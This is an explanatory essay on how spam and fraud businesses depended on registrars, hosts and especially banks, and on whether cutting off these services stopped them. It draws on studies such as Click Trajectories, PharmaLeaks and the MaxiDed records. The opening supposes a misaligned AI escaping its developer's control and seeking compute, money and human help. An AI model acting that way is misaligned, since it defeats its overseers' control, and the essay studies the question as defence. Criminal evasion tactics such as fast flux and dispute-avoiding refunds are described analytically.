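# Cutting off the money and servers behind spam and fraud, and whether the same could be done to a misaligned AI

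## How spam made money and what makes a service a chokepoint

Spam is unsolicited bulk messaging, and around 2010 most email spam was advertising. Typical goods were prescription drugs sold without a prescription, copies of luxury watches and handbags, and pirated software. The senders earned nothing until somebody bought, and besides the email, a sale also required a domain name, a web server, a bank that would accept card payments and someone to ship the goods. For a long time defenders worked almost entirely on keeping spam out of inboxes. Towards the end of the 2000s, some of them began to put pressure on the hosting firms, domain sellers and banks that the business depended on.

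The same approach might matter for misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. If such a system escaped its developer's control, it would need processors to run on, and it might need money, accounts and human help to get them. Could the suppliers of those things cut it off, and would it stay cut off?

### Three stages of a sale

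According to *The Partnerka* (Samosseiko, 2009), early spammers harvested addresses, wrote and sent the messages, and processed the orders with only their relatives to help. New anti-spam laws made this riskier, and the trade reorganised into specialised roles. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) maps the reorganised trade in three stages: advertising, click support and realization.

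Advertising is everything that gets a person to click on a link. Defenders had closed the open mail relays that spammers once used and had begun to blacklist the addresses of known senders, so by 2010 much of the sending came from botnets. A botnet is a network of infected computers controlled by someone other than their owners. Its operator uses command-and-control servers to send the computers instructions (for spam, what to write and to whom) and collect their reports. One infected computer is easy to replace, but a botnet that loses contact with all its control servers stops receiving instructions. Defenders therefore took an interest in the firms that hosted those servers, such as McColo in California.

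Click support is the infrastructure that takes someone from a spam link to the shop's website. The link contains a domain name, which the spammer buys from a registrar or a reseller. A name server translates that name into a numerical address, and a web server at that address delivers the shop's pages. Defenders can target all three, and spammers adapted to each kind of attack. Some advertised a throwaway domain that forwarded visitors to a longer-lived one; 32% of the links that Levchenko and colleagues followed redirected at least once. Others paid extra for bulletproof hosting, sold on the promise that the firm would ignore complaints and takedown requests. Others used fast flux, which spread a site's apparent location over thousands of infected computers that relayed visitors to the real server, so shutting down any one address achieved little.

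Realization is the step in which the shop takes the visitor's payment and a supplier ships the product. Suppliers usually posted goods straight to the customer, so the shop didn't need a warehouse. Sellers had a good commercial reason to send the goods rather than just keep the money, since a customer who receives nothing disputes the charge, and a shop with too many disputes could lose its ability to take cards.

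### One order from Pharmacy Express

Levchenko and colleagues illustrate the chain with one case from their data. On 27 October 2010, the Grum botnet delivered an email disguised as a message from the official Viagra site, with a picture of tablets and their prices. The picture linked to a Russian domain registered nine days earlier with a Russian registrar. The name server was in China and the web server was in Brazil. The site was a shop called Pharmacy Express, one of the brands of a Russian business known as Mailien.

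At checkout, the shop sent the buyer to a separate payment site, which ran on a machine in Turkey. It took the card number and delivery address and returned an order number. The buyer then received an email with a tracking number and a contact for questions. The buyer's bank sent the money to Azerigazbank in Baku, Azerbaijan. Ten days later, a cushioned white envelope of blister-packed tablets arrived, with postal markings that indicated a supplier in Chennai, India.

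After the email got through, this sale depended on at least six suppliers: the registrar, the name server host, the shop host, the payment page host, the bank, and the drug shipper. If any of them had refused, the sale would have been interrupted. How long the interruption would have lasted depends on what Mailien would have had to do to find another supplier, which we can't learn from one order.

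### Affiliate programs

Mailien was an affiliate program, a business that runs the shop, payments and shipping and pays spammers a commission on the sales they bring in. McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *PharmaLeaks*, put the usual commission for drugs at 30% to 40% of gross revenue. The program also supplied shop templates, customer service and statistics that let affiliates track their sales. Legitimate retailers such as Amazon also run affiliate programs, but programs like Mailien differed in the goods they sold and in the advertising methods that many of them tolerated.

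Both sides gained from the split. The spammer could concentrate on attracting visitors and could take the botnet to another program, so it kept its value if one program closed. Spammers with high sales bargained for better commissions by threatening to leave. The program kept some distance from the crime of breaking into computers. It also did not have to guess which kind of advertising would work, because it paid only for completed sales and left hundreds of affiliates to experiment at their own expense. The operators of several of the largest botnets, including Grum, Rustock and Storm, worked as affiliates.

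Closing a program leaves the people who advertised for it able to keep spamming, but a defender can benefit from the fact that the program handles the money for all of them. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains that even where an affiliate hosts the shop, the billing details go to a site that the program operates. Thousands of domains and many competing spammers may therefore rely on a handful of merchant accounts, which sellers use to take card payments.

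### How a card payment works

A purchase with Visa or Mastercard involves at least five parties: the customer, the merchant, a bank for each of them, and the card network that connects the banks and sets their rules. The customer's bank, which issued the card, is called the issuing bank, and the merchant's bank is called the acquiring bank.

When the customer enters a card number, the merchant passes it and the price to the acquiring bank, which asks the issuing bank for approval over the card network. The issuing bank can consider the amount, the customer's available funds or credit, the country, the identity of the acquiring bank and a code for the merchant's line of business (5912 for pharmacies), and it often answers within moments. Approval only reserves the money. The banks transfer it later, commonly after about a day, when they settle a batch of transactions together. Because the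 transaction record identifies the acquiring bank, an investigator who buys something from a spam shop can learn, with the issuing bank's help, which bank holds the shop's merchant account.

An acquiring bank has to care about what its merchants do because it can be liable for their refunds. Customers can contest a charge many months after paying it, and a successful challenge, called a chargeback, takes the money back from the merchant. If the merchant has disappeared, the bank bears the loss and the fees, so banks charge riskier merchants more. According to McCoy and colleagues in *Priceless*, an ordinary shop might pay under 2% of its revenue for card processing, while a seller of online pharmaceuticals might pay a specialised intermediary 10% or more. High-risk merchants also face a holdback, a share of revenue that the bank keeps for months to cover refunds and fines. This was commonly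 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days. For a merchant with steady sales of $1 million a month, the bank would hold between $300,000 and $600,000 at any time, and the merchant could lose all of it if the bank expelled it for criminal conduct.

The card network enforces this responsibility by contract. Visa's current rules (2024) make acquiring banks liable for their merchants' actions. Each merchant agreement must recognise Visa's right to limit or end it, and must allow the bank to withdraw card acceptance from a merchant whose activity harms the payment system. Visa also monitors fraud and disputes. According to Digital Transactions' *A Year into VAMP, Visa Issues New Dispute Resolution Tools* (2026), its monitoring program flags a merchant when its ratio passes 1.5%, but flags an acquiring bank at 0.5% and places it in a more serious category at 0.7%. A bank can therefore be flagged for its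 merchants' combined ratio even when most of them are individually under the limit.

### Four tests for a chokepoint

A filter works on one message at a time. Blocking a message does the spammer little harm, because sending another copy costs almost nothing. RFE/RL cites an estimate that selling $100 worth of Viagra took more than 12 million emails. A business that already expects nearly every message to fail can make up for many more failures by sending more. Samosseiko reports that filters did cut into spammers' profits and pushed many into other channels, such as manipulated search results and forum posts. This was displacement, which means that an attacker's activity moves to another supplier, method or kind of crime. The shops and their bank accounts kept operating, and customers reached the shops by a different route.

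A chokepoint is a service that an attacker needs, can get from only a few suppliers, and cannot replace quickly or cheaply. Whether defenders can use one depends on who can withdraw the service and how fast. These conditions give four tests to apply to a service.

First, a service is a chokepoint only if few suppliers are willing to provide it. The world has thousands of banks and thousands of hosting firms. Levchenko and colleagues argue that spammers had a practically unlimited supply of hosting, because they could fall back on millions of infected computers, but that few banks would knowingly process high-risk payments. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Counting current suppliers is not enough, because customers may be able to switch to others. For example, one registrar might sell a large share of spam domains only because it is cheap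 this month, and its customers could go elsewhere tomorrow.

The second test is a high switching cost. Levchenko and colleagues treat the damage from losing a service as the sum of two things, the cost of an equivalent replacement and the revenue forgone in the meantime. If a replacement costs *C*, takes *t* days to arrange, and the business takes in *R* a day while it is working, then the switching cost is *C* + *Rt*. Prices and delays from *Click Trajectories* and *Priceless* show how far apart the services were:

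| Service | Price around 2010–2012 | Time to replace | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected computers | $5–10 per thousand in Asia, about $200 per thousand in the West | On demand | Hardly anyone, as the sellers are criminals |
| Web hosting | From about $30 a month for a bulletproof virtual server | On demand | Hosting firm, or the network that connects it |
| Domain name | Under $1 in bulk | Minutes | Registrar or registry |
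| Merchant account | Setup fees, plus any lost holdback | Five days at best, often weeks | Acquiring bank or card network |

The merchant with sales of $1 million a month would miss more than $450,000 in revenue during two weeks without card payments, plus whatever the old bank keeps. This is close to a worst case, because it assumes the merchant has no second account in reserve. The merchant would also lose less profit than revenue, since a program that sells nothing pays no commissions.

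Third, somebody must be both able and willing to refuse the service, and the party that is able may not be the one that is willing. When RFE/RL asked Azerigazbank about the spam payments, its head of public relations replied that the bank was breaking no law and would stop if Visa or Azerbaijani legislation prohibited them. The bank could refuse the payments but saw no reason to. Visa had the authority to prohibit them, but Levchenko and colleagues concluded from the volume of sales that any pressure from the card networks was then too weak to stop the trade. They also doubted that selling such goods was illegal in the banks' countries. They looked instead to American issuing banks, at the other end of the transaction, which could decline certain kinds of payment to the acquiring banks that served spammers. American issuers had already had to do something similar with online gambling.

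The last test is whether a defender can act faster than the attacker can replace what was lost. Domain names fail it badly, since a complaint to a registrar takes longer than buying another name. Levchenko and colleagues expected that persuading acquiring banks one by one would probably also be too slow, because a spammer could open an account at another bank sooner. They thought a blacklist used by the issuing banks would work better, because a modest number of undercover purchases would reveal each new acquiring bank within days, while spammers needed days or weeks to find one. They called this "a rare asymmetry favoring the anti-spam community", but expected significant political obstacles. The idea was still a hypothesis in 2011. A year later, several of the same researchers acknowledged in *Priceless* that they had had no data to test it and had known of few concerted attempts to cut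 off spammers' payments.

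## What infiltrated campaigns and leaked ledgers show about spam profits

Whether a spam business can survive the loss of a supplier depends partly on how much money it makes, and for years outsiders could only guess at the amount. *Show Me the Money*, by Kanich, Weaver and colleagues, cites estimates ranging from $2 million a day for a single botnet to claims that spammers made little money. Researchers narrowed this range by intercepting a botnet's instructions, comparing the order numbers on their own purchases, and analysing sales records leaked during a feud between two spam businesses.

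### Counting the sales from one botnet

In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured how often spam leads to a sale by interfering with a botnet called Storm. Most of Storm's infected computers received their instructions through other infected computers that acted as relays. The researchers infected eight of their own machines, which became relays, and changed the instructions passing through them so that emails linked to the researchers' copy of a spam pharmacy instead of the original. The experiment caused no extra spam to be sent, and the copy never asked for a card number. When a visitor clicked "Checkout", the site returned an error and the researchers counted a sale.

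Over 26 days in March and April 2008, the relays passed on orders to send 347.6 million pharmacy emails. The recipients' mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million of them, or 23.8%. The site got 10,522 visits, and 28 people tried to buy something. Their shopping carts totaled $2,731.88. The researchers estimated they had seen about 1.5% of Storm, so the whole botnet would have generated sales of about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when the campaign was active. At the higher rate, a full year of pharmacy spam would bring in around $3.5 million.

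This is far below $2 million a day, but it rests on very few sales. A count of 28 is consistent with a true average between about 19 and 40, and that uncertainty alone would put the annual figure between $2.3 million and $5 million. All 28 sales also came from a single campaign by one botnet, because the experiment's two other campaigns spread Storm's own malware and sold nothing. The researchers warned others not to apply their conversion rates elsewhere. They also couldn't tell how many of the 28 buyers' cards would have worked.

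### How volume makes up for losses

A spammer's sales can be written as a product:

revenue = messages × delivery rate × conversion rate × order value × share of payments approved

The conversion rate here is the number of attempted purchases per delivered email. The first four terms come from the Storm experiment. The last comes from McCoy and colleagues' *PharmaLeaks*, which found that payment eventually went through for 91% of sales at two large pharmacy programs, sometimes after the first attempt had failed.

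| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Messages | 347.6 million |
| Delivery rate | 23.8% |
| Conversion rate | About 1 in 3 million |
| Order value | $97.57 |
| Share of payments approved | 91% |
| **Revenue** | **About $2,490** |

If a new filter halved the delivery rate, revenue would fall to about $1,245, and the spammer could restore it by sending 695 million messages instead of 348 million. Doubling the volume would also work if half as many readers bought, or if banks approved half as many payments. Storm's operators already faced much stricter filters than this. In the researchers' test accounts, Hotmail let none of the pharmacy emails into the inbox and Gmail let in fewer than 1 in 10,000. Taking down the advertised website would cause only a partial loss unless defenders acted very quickly, because most visitors came within 24 hours of the email being sent.

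But sending more email to offset filtering is profitable only if the extra messages are cheap, as they are for someone who already owns a botnet. *Spamalytics* cites a retail price of just under $80 per million emails. At that price, someone who hired a botnet would have spent more than $25,000 on this campaign, about ten times its sales, and doubling the volume would have doubled the loss. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's operators were advertising the pharmacy themselves, since their main cost would have been the labour of a few programmers.

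Payments are different because all the affiliates of a program share them. If affiliate *i* brings in orders worth *Sᵢ*, and banks approve a share *a* of them, then:

program revenue = *a* × (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + … + *Sₙ*)

When defenders shut down one affiliate's botnet, one term in the brackets goes to zero and the others don't change. If *a* goes to zero, the program earns nothing from any affiliate, however much spam they send.

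*a* reaches zero only if the program loses all its payment providers at once. McCoy and colleagues found that RX-Promotion, a Russian pharmacy program, relied on one partner for nearly all its processing. Two larger programs under common ownership, GlavMed and SpamIt, used 21 providers over about three years, but three of those providers handled 84% of the revenue, and almost half never processed a significant volume. If the programs had lost the top three, the others might not have been able to take over.

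### From order numbers to ledgers

Storm's sales were only a small part of what the affiliate programs took in. To estimate a whole program's sales, *Show Me the Money* relied on the fact that many shops number their orders consecutively. If a purchase today gets order number 1,000 and another tomorrow gets 1,500, the shop has received about 500 orders in between. The researchers made repeated purchases from seven pharmacy programs and three sellers of pirated software. They also placed pairs of orders a few seconds apart to check that the numbers weren't simply based on the time. The numbers almost always went up by one, except at RX-Promotion, where they went up by two.

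In early 2011, the seven pharmacy programs were receiving more than 82,000 orders a month and the three software sellers more than 37,000. Using prices weighted by each product's popularity, the researchers estimated monthly revenue at $2.4 million for EvaPharmacy, the largest of the pharmacies, and $1 million for GlavMed. The method counts attempted orders, including those that banks later decline, and does not measure costs or profits.

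The leaked records fill some of these gaps. The owners of RX-Promotion and of GlavMed and SpamIt had fallen out, and people on each side apparently broke into the other's systems and released what they found. McCoy and colleagues obtained the GlavMed and SpamIt databases, a year of RX-Promotion's sales to American customers, and seven months of its balance sheets. The records covered more than $185 million in sales. The researchers had earlier bought products from all three programs, and they found all of their orders in the data. They couldn't rule out that someone had altered some entries, but forging the whole collection would have taken a great deal of work.

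The records also made it possible to check the order-number method. GlavMed and SpamIt completed 8% to 35% fewer orders than the method would have given, but the average order was worth $115 to $135 rather than the $100 the researchers had assumed. The two errors largely cancelled out, so the revenue estimates were within 13% of the true figures.

Repeat orders made up 27% of GlavMed's average revenue and 38% of SpamIt's. A satisfied customer presumably doesn't need another spam email to come back, so better filters would do little to stop these sales, but the customer still has to pay by card.

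### Were thin margins a weakness?

RX-Promotion's balance sheets cover March to September 2010, when it took in $7.8 million. They divide up as follows:

| Item | Share of revenue |
|---|---|
| Affiliate commissions | 38.1% |
| Goods and shipping | 17.6% |
| Payment processing | 13.2% |
| Other direct costs | 1.9% |
| Domain names | 1.5% |
| Fines | 1.4% |
| Servers and hosting | 0.8% |
| Staff, customer service, marketing and other overheads | 9.1% |
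| **Profit** | **16.3%** |

In chat logs from GlavMed and SpamIt, participants mention a profit of 10% to 20%. McCoy and colleagues concluded that even a modest economic disruption could endanger such businesses. *Spamalytics* had inferred something similar from the high price of sending spam.

The balance sheet supports this for only some disruptions. Doubling the price of hosting would have cut RX-Promotion's profit from 16.3% of revenue to 15.5%, while doubling the price of payment processing would have cut it to about 3%. Raising a spammer's hosting costs is therefore nearly pointless unless defenders can raise them many times over.

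A fall in sales threatens a program less than its profit margin suggests, because most of its costs, such as commissions and tablets, fall too. Out of every $100 in sales, RX-Promotion spent about $71 on direct costs and $13 on overheads, leaving a profit of $16. If overheads had stayed fixed, the program would have lost money only if sales fell by more than about 56%. It might also have been able to raise its prices. GlavMed and SpamIt sold Viagra for an average of 25 times what they paid for it, but ten tablets at GlavMed cost $42.57, compared with $193.99 for the brand-name product.

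RX-Promotion's records show that in May 2010, after a complaint from Visa, it lost card processing for controlled drugs such as opioid painkillers and took twelve weeks to get it back. These drugs brought in 48% of revenue when the program could take cards for them. RX-Promotion lost those sales and paid large fines. Its average commission rate also went up, because it had been paying affiliates about ten percentage points less on controlled drugs than on other products. It made a loss in at least one month.

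RX-Promotion still took in $609,000 in 27 days in the middle of the outage, according to payment records cited in *Show Me the Money*. Processing resumed in August through new accounts at banks in Azerbaijan, and September was the best month on the balance sheets, with a profit of more than 30%. Losing part of its payment processing hurt the program within weeks, but the records show no lasting damage.

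### Program losses and affiliate losses

Affiliates earned nothing until a payment went through, so some posted the order numbers of pending sales on GlavMed's forum. A declined payment caused immediate losses of similar size for the affiliate and the program. If a $100 payment failed, the affiliate lost a commission of perhaps $30 to $40 and had already paid for the advertising. On RX-Promotion's figures, the program lost about $29 that would have gone towards overheads and profit.

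When a bank closed an account, the program paid the fines and could lose the holdback that the bank kept. GlavMed and SpamIt's operators assumed they might never see this money. But an affiliate could move to a competitor, as one large SpamIt affiliate did in 2010 when it joined RX-Promotion.

Averages across affiliates are misleading, however, because the top 10% brought in between 75% and 90% of revenue at all three programs. The median affiliate earned $292 a year at GlavMed, $428 at RX-Promotion and $3,320 at SpamIt, which admitted members by invitation. The five highest earners each made more than $1 million in a single year. The programs would have lost little revenue if every affiliate below the median had quit. Losing the top three to ten affiliates would have put 25% to 40% of a program's revenue at risk.

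These top earners were often not the people who ran the famous botnets. The highest earner, with about $4.6 million, advertised on the web rather than by email, so shutting down a botnet wouldn't have directly affected that income. The operators of the Rustock botnet received more than $1.9 million, while the operator of Storm received only $169,000 for advertising SpamIt's sites directly.

This last figure is much lower than the earlier estimate for Storm would imply. Half of $3.5 million a year, the share that *Spamalytics* assumed would go to the affiliate, is ten times as much as the operator received from SpamIt over the whole period. Perhaps the operator earned more from other programs, or rented the botnet to affiliates who collected the commissions under their own names. Storm may also have sent much less pharmacy spam over the year than the extrapolation assumed. The ledgers don't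 show which explanation is right. They also don't record what affiliates spent on advertising, so they show that a few affiliates had very large incomes, but not whether those affiliates had thin profit margins.

### How fake-antivirus sellers protected their merchant accounts

Fake antivirus software warns people about infections that don't exist and charges to remove them. Its sellers depended on card payments as much as the pharmacies did, but they struggled more to keep their merchant accounts, because customers who discover the trick have good reason to dispute the charge.

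In 2011, Stone-Gross and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, studied three of these businesses and found that they used refunds to keep disputed charges below the level at which they would lose their accounts. According to Dark Reading's *Researchers Dissect The Underground Economy Of Fake Antivirus Software*, the sellers refunded 3%, 7.1% and 8.5% of their sales, and one of them issued more than 150,000 refunds. Payment processors charged them 8% to 20% of each transaction. Some processors knew the software was fake, and one told a seller to rename its product so that people who searched for it on Google wouldn't find out.

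In Infosecurity Magazine's *Follow the Money*, Stone-Gross explains that a seller could also make disputes less conspicuous to the processor and the card company by spreading its sales over many merchant accounts, perhaps 50. To keep disputes down, one business paid $6,000 to $7,000 a month for a bogus technical support service to convince customers that the product was real.

KrebsOnSecurity (2010) reports that in one wave of attacks, only 163 of 1,678 victims disputed the charge with their bank. Victims of a related attack said that the program had made their computers unusable and then vanished as soon as they paid, which may have given them less reason to dispute the charge. Still, the dispute rate in the first case was nearly 10%, far above the 1.5% at which Visa now flags a merchant. The rules in 2010 were different, but a seller with so many disputes would have had good reason to pay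 for refunds and support staff.

The money these businesses spent on avoiding disputes is good evidence that they valued their merchant accounts, but weaker evidence that closing an account would have stopped them. If a seller really did divide its sales evenly among 50 accounts, losing one would have cost it 2% of its revenue until it found a replacement.

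## Mapping the spam supply chain down to three banks

A seller with 50 merchant accounts might hold them all at two or three banks, and a defender who could influence those banks would not need to find every account. In 2010, outsiders didn't know how many banks, registrars and hosting firms the spam shops used. To count them, Levchenko and colleagues followed the links in spam emails, worked out which affiliate program was behind each shop, and bought goods from the main programs.

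### From a billion links to 45 programs

The links came from seven feeds from other organisations and from captive copies of several spam botnets. Most of these feeds collected mail sent to domains or accounts with no real users, so nearly everything that arrived was spam. Between 1 August and 31 October 2010, the researchers gathered 969 million links to 17.8 million domains. The Rustock botnet accounted for 13.6 million of these domains because it was sending out made-up names to clutter the blacklists that spam filters use.

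Links to the same domain almost always led to the same program, so the researchers did not have to open a billion pages. They tried nearly 15 million links, giving priority to domains they hadn't seen before, and retrieved usable pages from more than 6 million. The domains they tried covered 98% of all the links. Automated browsers opened each link within 30 minutes of its arrival. They connected from many internet addresses because spammers blocked visitors they took for security companies. Separate software looked up the name servers and web servers behind each domain, repeating its queries until it stopped finding new addresses, because a single query would have missed most of the machines behind a site that used fast flux.

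The researchers then had to work out who ran the shops. They used software to group pages whose code was about 75% alike, and searched for keywords such as "Viagra", "Rolex" and "Microsoft" to find the groups that sold drugs, replicas or software. Next they wrote search patterns to match the quirks of each program's shops. They had the complete source code for the GlavMed and RX-Promotion sites, which helped with those two. They also inspected 1,675 of the groups that hadn't matched the keywords and found no shops among them.

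This left 45 programs and shop brands with 69,002 domains, which accounted for 38% of the links. Four businesses had most of the spam volume for the three kinds of goods: RX-Promotion (25%), Mailien (23%), GlavMed (10%) and ZedCash (19%), which sold drugs, herbal remedies and replicas under many brand names.

### The test purchases

A shop's web pages don't reveal where it banks, so the researchers tried to place 120 orders. They used a new prepaid Visa card for each, and the card issuer gave them the transaction records. To get past the shops' fraud checks, they connected through internet addresses near the delivery addresses. They bought only over-the-counter and herbal remedies, replicas, and software they already had licences for, and they spent no more than $277 with any program.

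Banks approved 76 of the orders and settled 56, and 49 of those 56 led to a delivery. Almost half of the failed orders were with ZedCash, which may have become suspicious of so many purchases. The researchers counted 13 acquiring banks across the 76 approved orders, although their table lists 14. Azerigazbank served six pharmacy programs, including RX-Promotion, GlavMed and Mailien's Pharmacy Express.

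Shops in the same program sent the same confirmation emails and, with two exceptions, used the same bank. The researchers therefore assumed that a program's other shops used that bank too, so 76 orders could represent hundreds of millions of links.

The purchases also revealed 13 suppliers of physical goods. Nearly all the pharmaceutical tablets came from India and all the replicas from China. Levchenko and colleagues saw no obvious bottleneck among the suppliers and guessed that replacements were plentiful, but they had ordered too few different products to be sure.

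### Concentration and replacement

To compare the services, the researchers calculated how much spam would lead nowhere if the largest provider of each service refused to supply it, then the two largest, and so on. They counted a website as blocked only when every server that hosted it went offline. The table puts the largest provider's share beside the cost of replacing it:

| Service | Largest provider | Share of spam | Available alternatives | Replacement |
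|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain registration | NauNet, Russia | Almost 40% | About 900 registrars accredited for domains such as .com | Cheap, within minutes |
| Web hosting | Evolva Telecom, Romania | Just over 10% | Thousands of hosting firms and millions of infected computers | Cheap, on demand |
| Card payments | Azerigazbank, Azerbaijan | Over 60% | Few banks willing to take the risk | Expensive, days or weeks |

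The researchers ranked banks above registrars as a target because spammers could replace a domain more easily than a bank. If the registrar NauNet had suspended every spam domain registered with it, almost 40% of the spam would have stopped working that day, but the spammers could have bought new domains from another registrar the next day. A program that lost its bank had to satisfy a new bank, a card network and usually a payment processor.

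A count of current suppliers can be misleading, as hosting shows. Just 100 internet addresses hosted the sites behind more than 80% of the spam. Another 2,336 addresses hosted the rest, and many of them served the same programs, so the programs had plenty of servers. Hosting looked concentrated because some affiliates sent far more spam than others and used only a few servers.

*Concentrating Correctly on Cybercrime Concentration* (Clayton, Moore and Christin, 2015) found that cybercrime researchers often discover a concentration and then suggest it is a chokepoint. The paper points out that criminals often concentrate their business because doing so is efficient.

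### What spammers did when registrars acted

*On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) examined how spammers responded to two events that put pressure on their domains.

Until late 2009, spammers liked Chinese domains, which end in .cn, because they had been on sale for one yuan, or about $0.10 to $0.15. In December 2009, the Chinese registry began to demand paper documents from buyers, and the lowest price rose to 69 yuan, about $10. Spammers stopped registering .cn domains almost at once. From mid-January they were registering as many Russian .ru domains as they had Chinese ones. For about six weeks they kept advertising .cn names they had already registered, then switched to .ru within a week. The overall volume of spam didn't fall. NauNet is a Russian registrar, so its large share later in 2010 may be partly due to this move.

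The other event was more selective. In September 2010, the American registrar eNom agreed to act on reports from LegitScript, a company that checks whether online pharmacies are legitimate. Liu and colleagues knew of 1,223 spam-advertised pharmacy domains registered with eNom, all ending in .com. By late January, eNom had frozen 825 of them, so the sites stopped working and the owners couldn't transfer the names. RX-Promotion seems to have reacted to the early seizures, since 100 of its domains moved to another registrar over three days in October.

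This cost spammers more than the Chinese policy had, because they lost domains they had already paid for. But eNom held only 9% of the pharmacy domains in the study, and it froze most of the 825 on 22 December, three months after the agreement. An earlier study of the Storm botnet found that spammers advertised a domain for less than six days on average, so they had probably stopped advertising many of the domains before eNom froze them.

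Liu and colleagues concluded that both interventions displaced spammers without noticeably reducing their activity. They thought a higher minimum price for domains worldwide would be a real burden on spammers. RX-Promotion's accounts support this. If domain prices had risen tenfold and the program had bought as many domains as before, its profit would have fallen from 16.3% of revenue to 2.8%. Everyone else registering a domain would also have paid the higher price.

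### Hosting seen from the inside

Levchenko and colleagues inferred from the outside that hosting was abundant. Police later obtained the records of one seller, MaxiDed, a bulletproof host that Dutch and Thai police shut down in May 2018. Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) analysed more than seven years of its orders and payments in *Platforms in Everything*. The records matched what police had intercepted in a wiretap that ran for over two years, so the operators are unlikely to have falsified them.

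MaxiDed ran a marketplace where 14 outside merchants offered servers that they would rent from ordinary hosting companies. It owned no network itself and kept 20% of each sale. The merchants marked which kinds of abuse each server allowed, such as sending spam or scanning other people's networks. Allowing abuse added surprisingly little to the price. The median physical server cost $146 a month if it allowed abuse and $95 if it didn't.

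Customers paid in advance and received no refund if the hosting company found out what they were doing and cut them off. They limited this risk by renting for short periods. Customers who wanted to forge the source addresses of their traffic, the activity most likely to cause trouble with a host, typically rented for a month at a time. When they lost a server early, they forfeited a median of six prepaid days, worth about $34 at the median price of $174 a month.

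The merchants drew on 394 hosting companies, 15 of which hosted half of the abuse-tolerant servers that MaxiDed sold. Noroozian and colleagues concluded that merchants could have moved to other hosts if those 15 had refused them. About 80% of the abuse-tolerant offers went unsold, so there was plenty of spare supply, and the two leading merchants had only five of the 15 companies in common.

The merchants were a better target. Two of them made 89% of the abuse-tolerant offers and most of the sales (the paper gives their share as 70% in one place and 94% in another). But an investigator would have struggled to find out they existed. Even MaxiDed's customers didn't know about them. The researchers checked public address records for a sample of servers, and only 24% showed that the hosting company had passed the address on to someone else. None of the records mentioned MaxiDed. Merchants who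 lost the marketplace could also take their offers to a competitor.

In its early years, MaxiDed depended more on WebMoney, an online payment system, than on any host. Most of its revenue came through WebMoney, and Noroozian and colleagues thought the service would have been a workable chokepoint at the time. At the end of 2013, MaxiDed began to take large numbers of Bitcoin payments, which gave it an alternative.

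The researchers also suggested that a small rise in costs might make a business like MaxiDed unsustainable. It made about $280,000 over the whole period, before paying for staff and offices, and it lost money in 2017 and 2018. But MaxiDed's owners had another source of income, a file-sharing site called DepFile that was a major hub for child sexual abuse material. DepFile made $4.4 million and never paid the roughly $400,000 it owed MaxiDed for servers. The owners could afford to keep MaxiDed open at a loss, and they may have valued it mainly as a source of servers for DepFile.

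### Testing the 95% figure

The evidence on hosting and registrars supports Levchenko and colleagues' view that those services were easy to replace. Their argument that banks were harder to replace rests on the finding that three banks handled 95% of payments, a figure that needs some explanation.

Adding up the programs' shares of spam gives a total of about 95% for the three banks. Azerigazbank's customers accounted for about 63% of the volume. Most of ZedCash's brands used a bank in St. Kitts and Nevis, which adds about 17%. DnB Nord in Latvia served EvaPharmacy, Online Pharmacy and one ZedCash brand, for another 15%. But just six businesses (RX-Promotion, Mailien, ZedCash, GlavMed, EvaPharmacy and Online Pharmacy) sent about 92% of the spam. Much of the concentration in banking therefore reflects concentration among the sellers, and the banks' shares could change by 20 percentage points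 or more if one large seller switched banks.

The percentages also measure spam volume rather than revenue. On their project page, Levchenko and colleagues describe Azerigazbank's 60% as a share of their own purchases, but in the paper it is a share of spam volume. EvaPharmacy had less than 9% of that volume, yet the order-number estimates put its revenue well ahead of GlavMed's. Weighted by sales, DnB Nord would probably have had a larger share and Azerigazbank a smaller one. The same three banks might still have had the largest shares, but the spam feeds aren't enough to tell, partly because they miss affiliates who advertised on the web rather than by email.

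A purchase reveals only the account that a program used for that order. Programs could have had others in reserve, and at least one, DrugRevenue, did. When a later DrugRevenue order failed because the card had insufficient funds, the program promptly tried again through two other banks. GlavMed and SpamIt's leaked records, with their 21 payment providers, also suggest that a few purchases would miss some of a program's options. Because the researchers always paid with Visa, they didn't learn which banks handled Mastercard payments.

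The figure covers drugs, replicas and software. The researchers left out pornography and gambling, also common in spam, for what they called institutional and procedural reasons. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) disputed press reports that closing the three banks would end spam, because a significant portion of spam didn't directly sell anything. A botnet operator who lost the pharmacy business could still send other kinds of spam.

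None of these points undermines the finding that the largest sellers of spam-advertised goods used very few banks. It is harder to tell whether the sellers could have found new banks. Levchenko and colleagues kept buying from the major programs for four months after the main study. Many programs stayed with the same bank, and most of those that switched went to another bank already on the list. The researchers took this as a sign that few banks would accept such customers.

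The one new bank was Bank Standard, also in Azerbaijan. RX-Promotion, GlavMed and Mailien all appear to have moved there from Azerigazbank around 25 January 2011. These three programs had sent almost 59% of the spam in the main study, so the most important bank on the list lost nearly all of this business at once, while the programs kept accepting card payments. The purchases don't show why the programs moved, what it cost them, or whether they had arranged the new accounts in advance, which would have been much easier than finding a new bank after a sudden expulsion. Still, the largest programs were able to replace the largest bank at least once.

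### A blacklist for issuing banks

If programs can move to a new bank, defenders need a way to follow them. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American issuing banks refuse certain payments to the acquiring banks known to serve spammers. Each payment request already identifies the acquiring bank by a number (404610 for Azerigazbank) and the merchant's business by a category code (5912 for pharmacies), and it indicates whether the customer presented a physical card. An issuer could therefore decline online pharmacy payments to Azerigazbank and still approve an American tourist's hotel bill in Baku.

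This would work only if spam shops reported their line of business honestly, and most of them did. All the software purchases and 85% of the pharmacy purchases carried the correct code, perhaps because Visa heavily fined acquiring banks for disguising risky merchants. ZedCash used a vaguer code for direct marketing, and a small pharmacy program called Greenline passed itself off as an electronics shop. If issuers had started to refuse payments by code, other programs would have had more reason to disguise their sales too. Issuers could then have refused more categories, but they would have blocked more honest merchants.

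Defenders could blacklist banks faster than spammers could replace them. Suppose defenders need three days to discover and list a new bank, and a program needs 14 days to find one. A program that starts looking only after a listing can take American cards for three days out of every 17, or about 18% of the time. It could stay open longer by applying to several banks in advance, but to stay open continuously it would need a new bank every three days. At that rate, it would use up all 14 banks in the researchers' table in six weeks.

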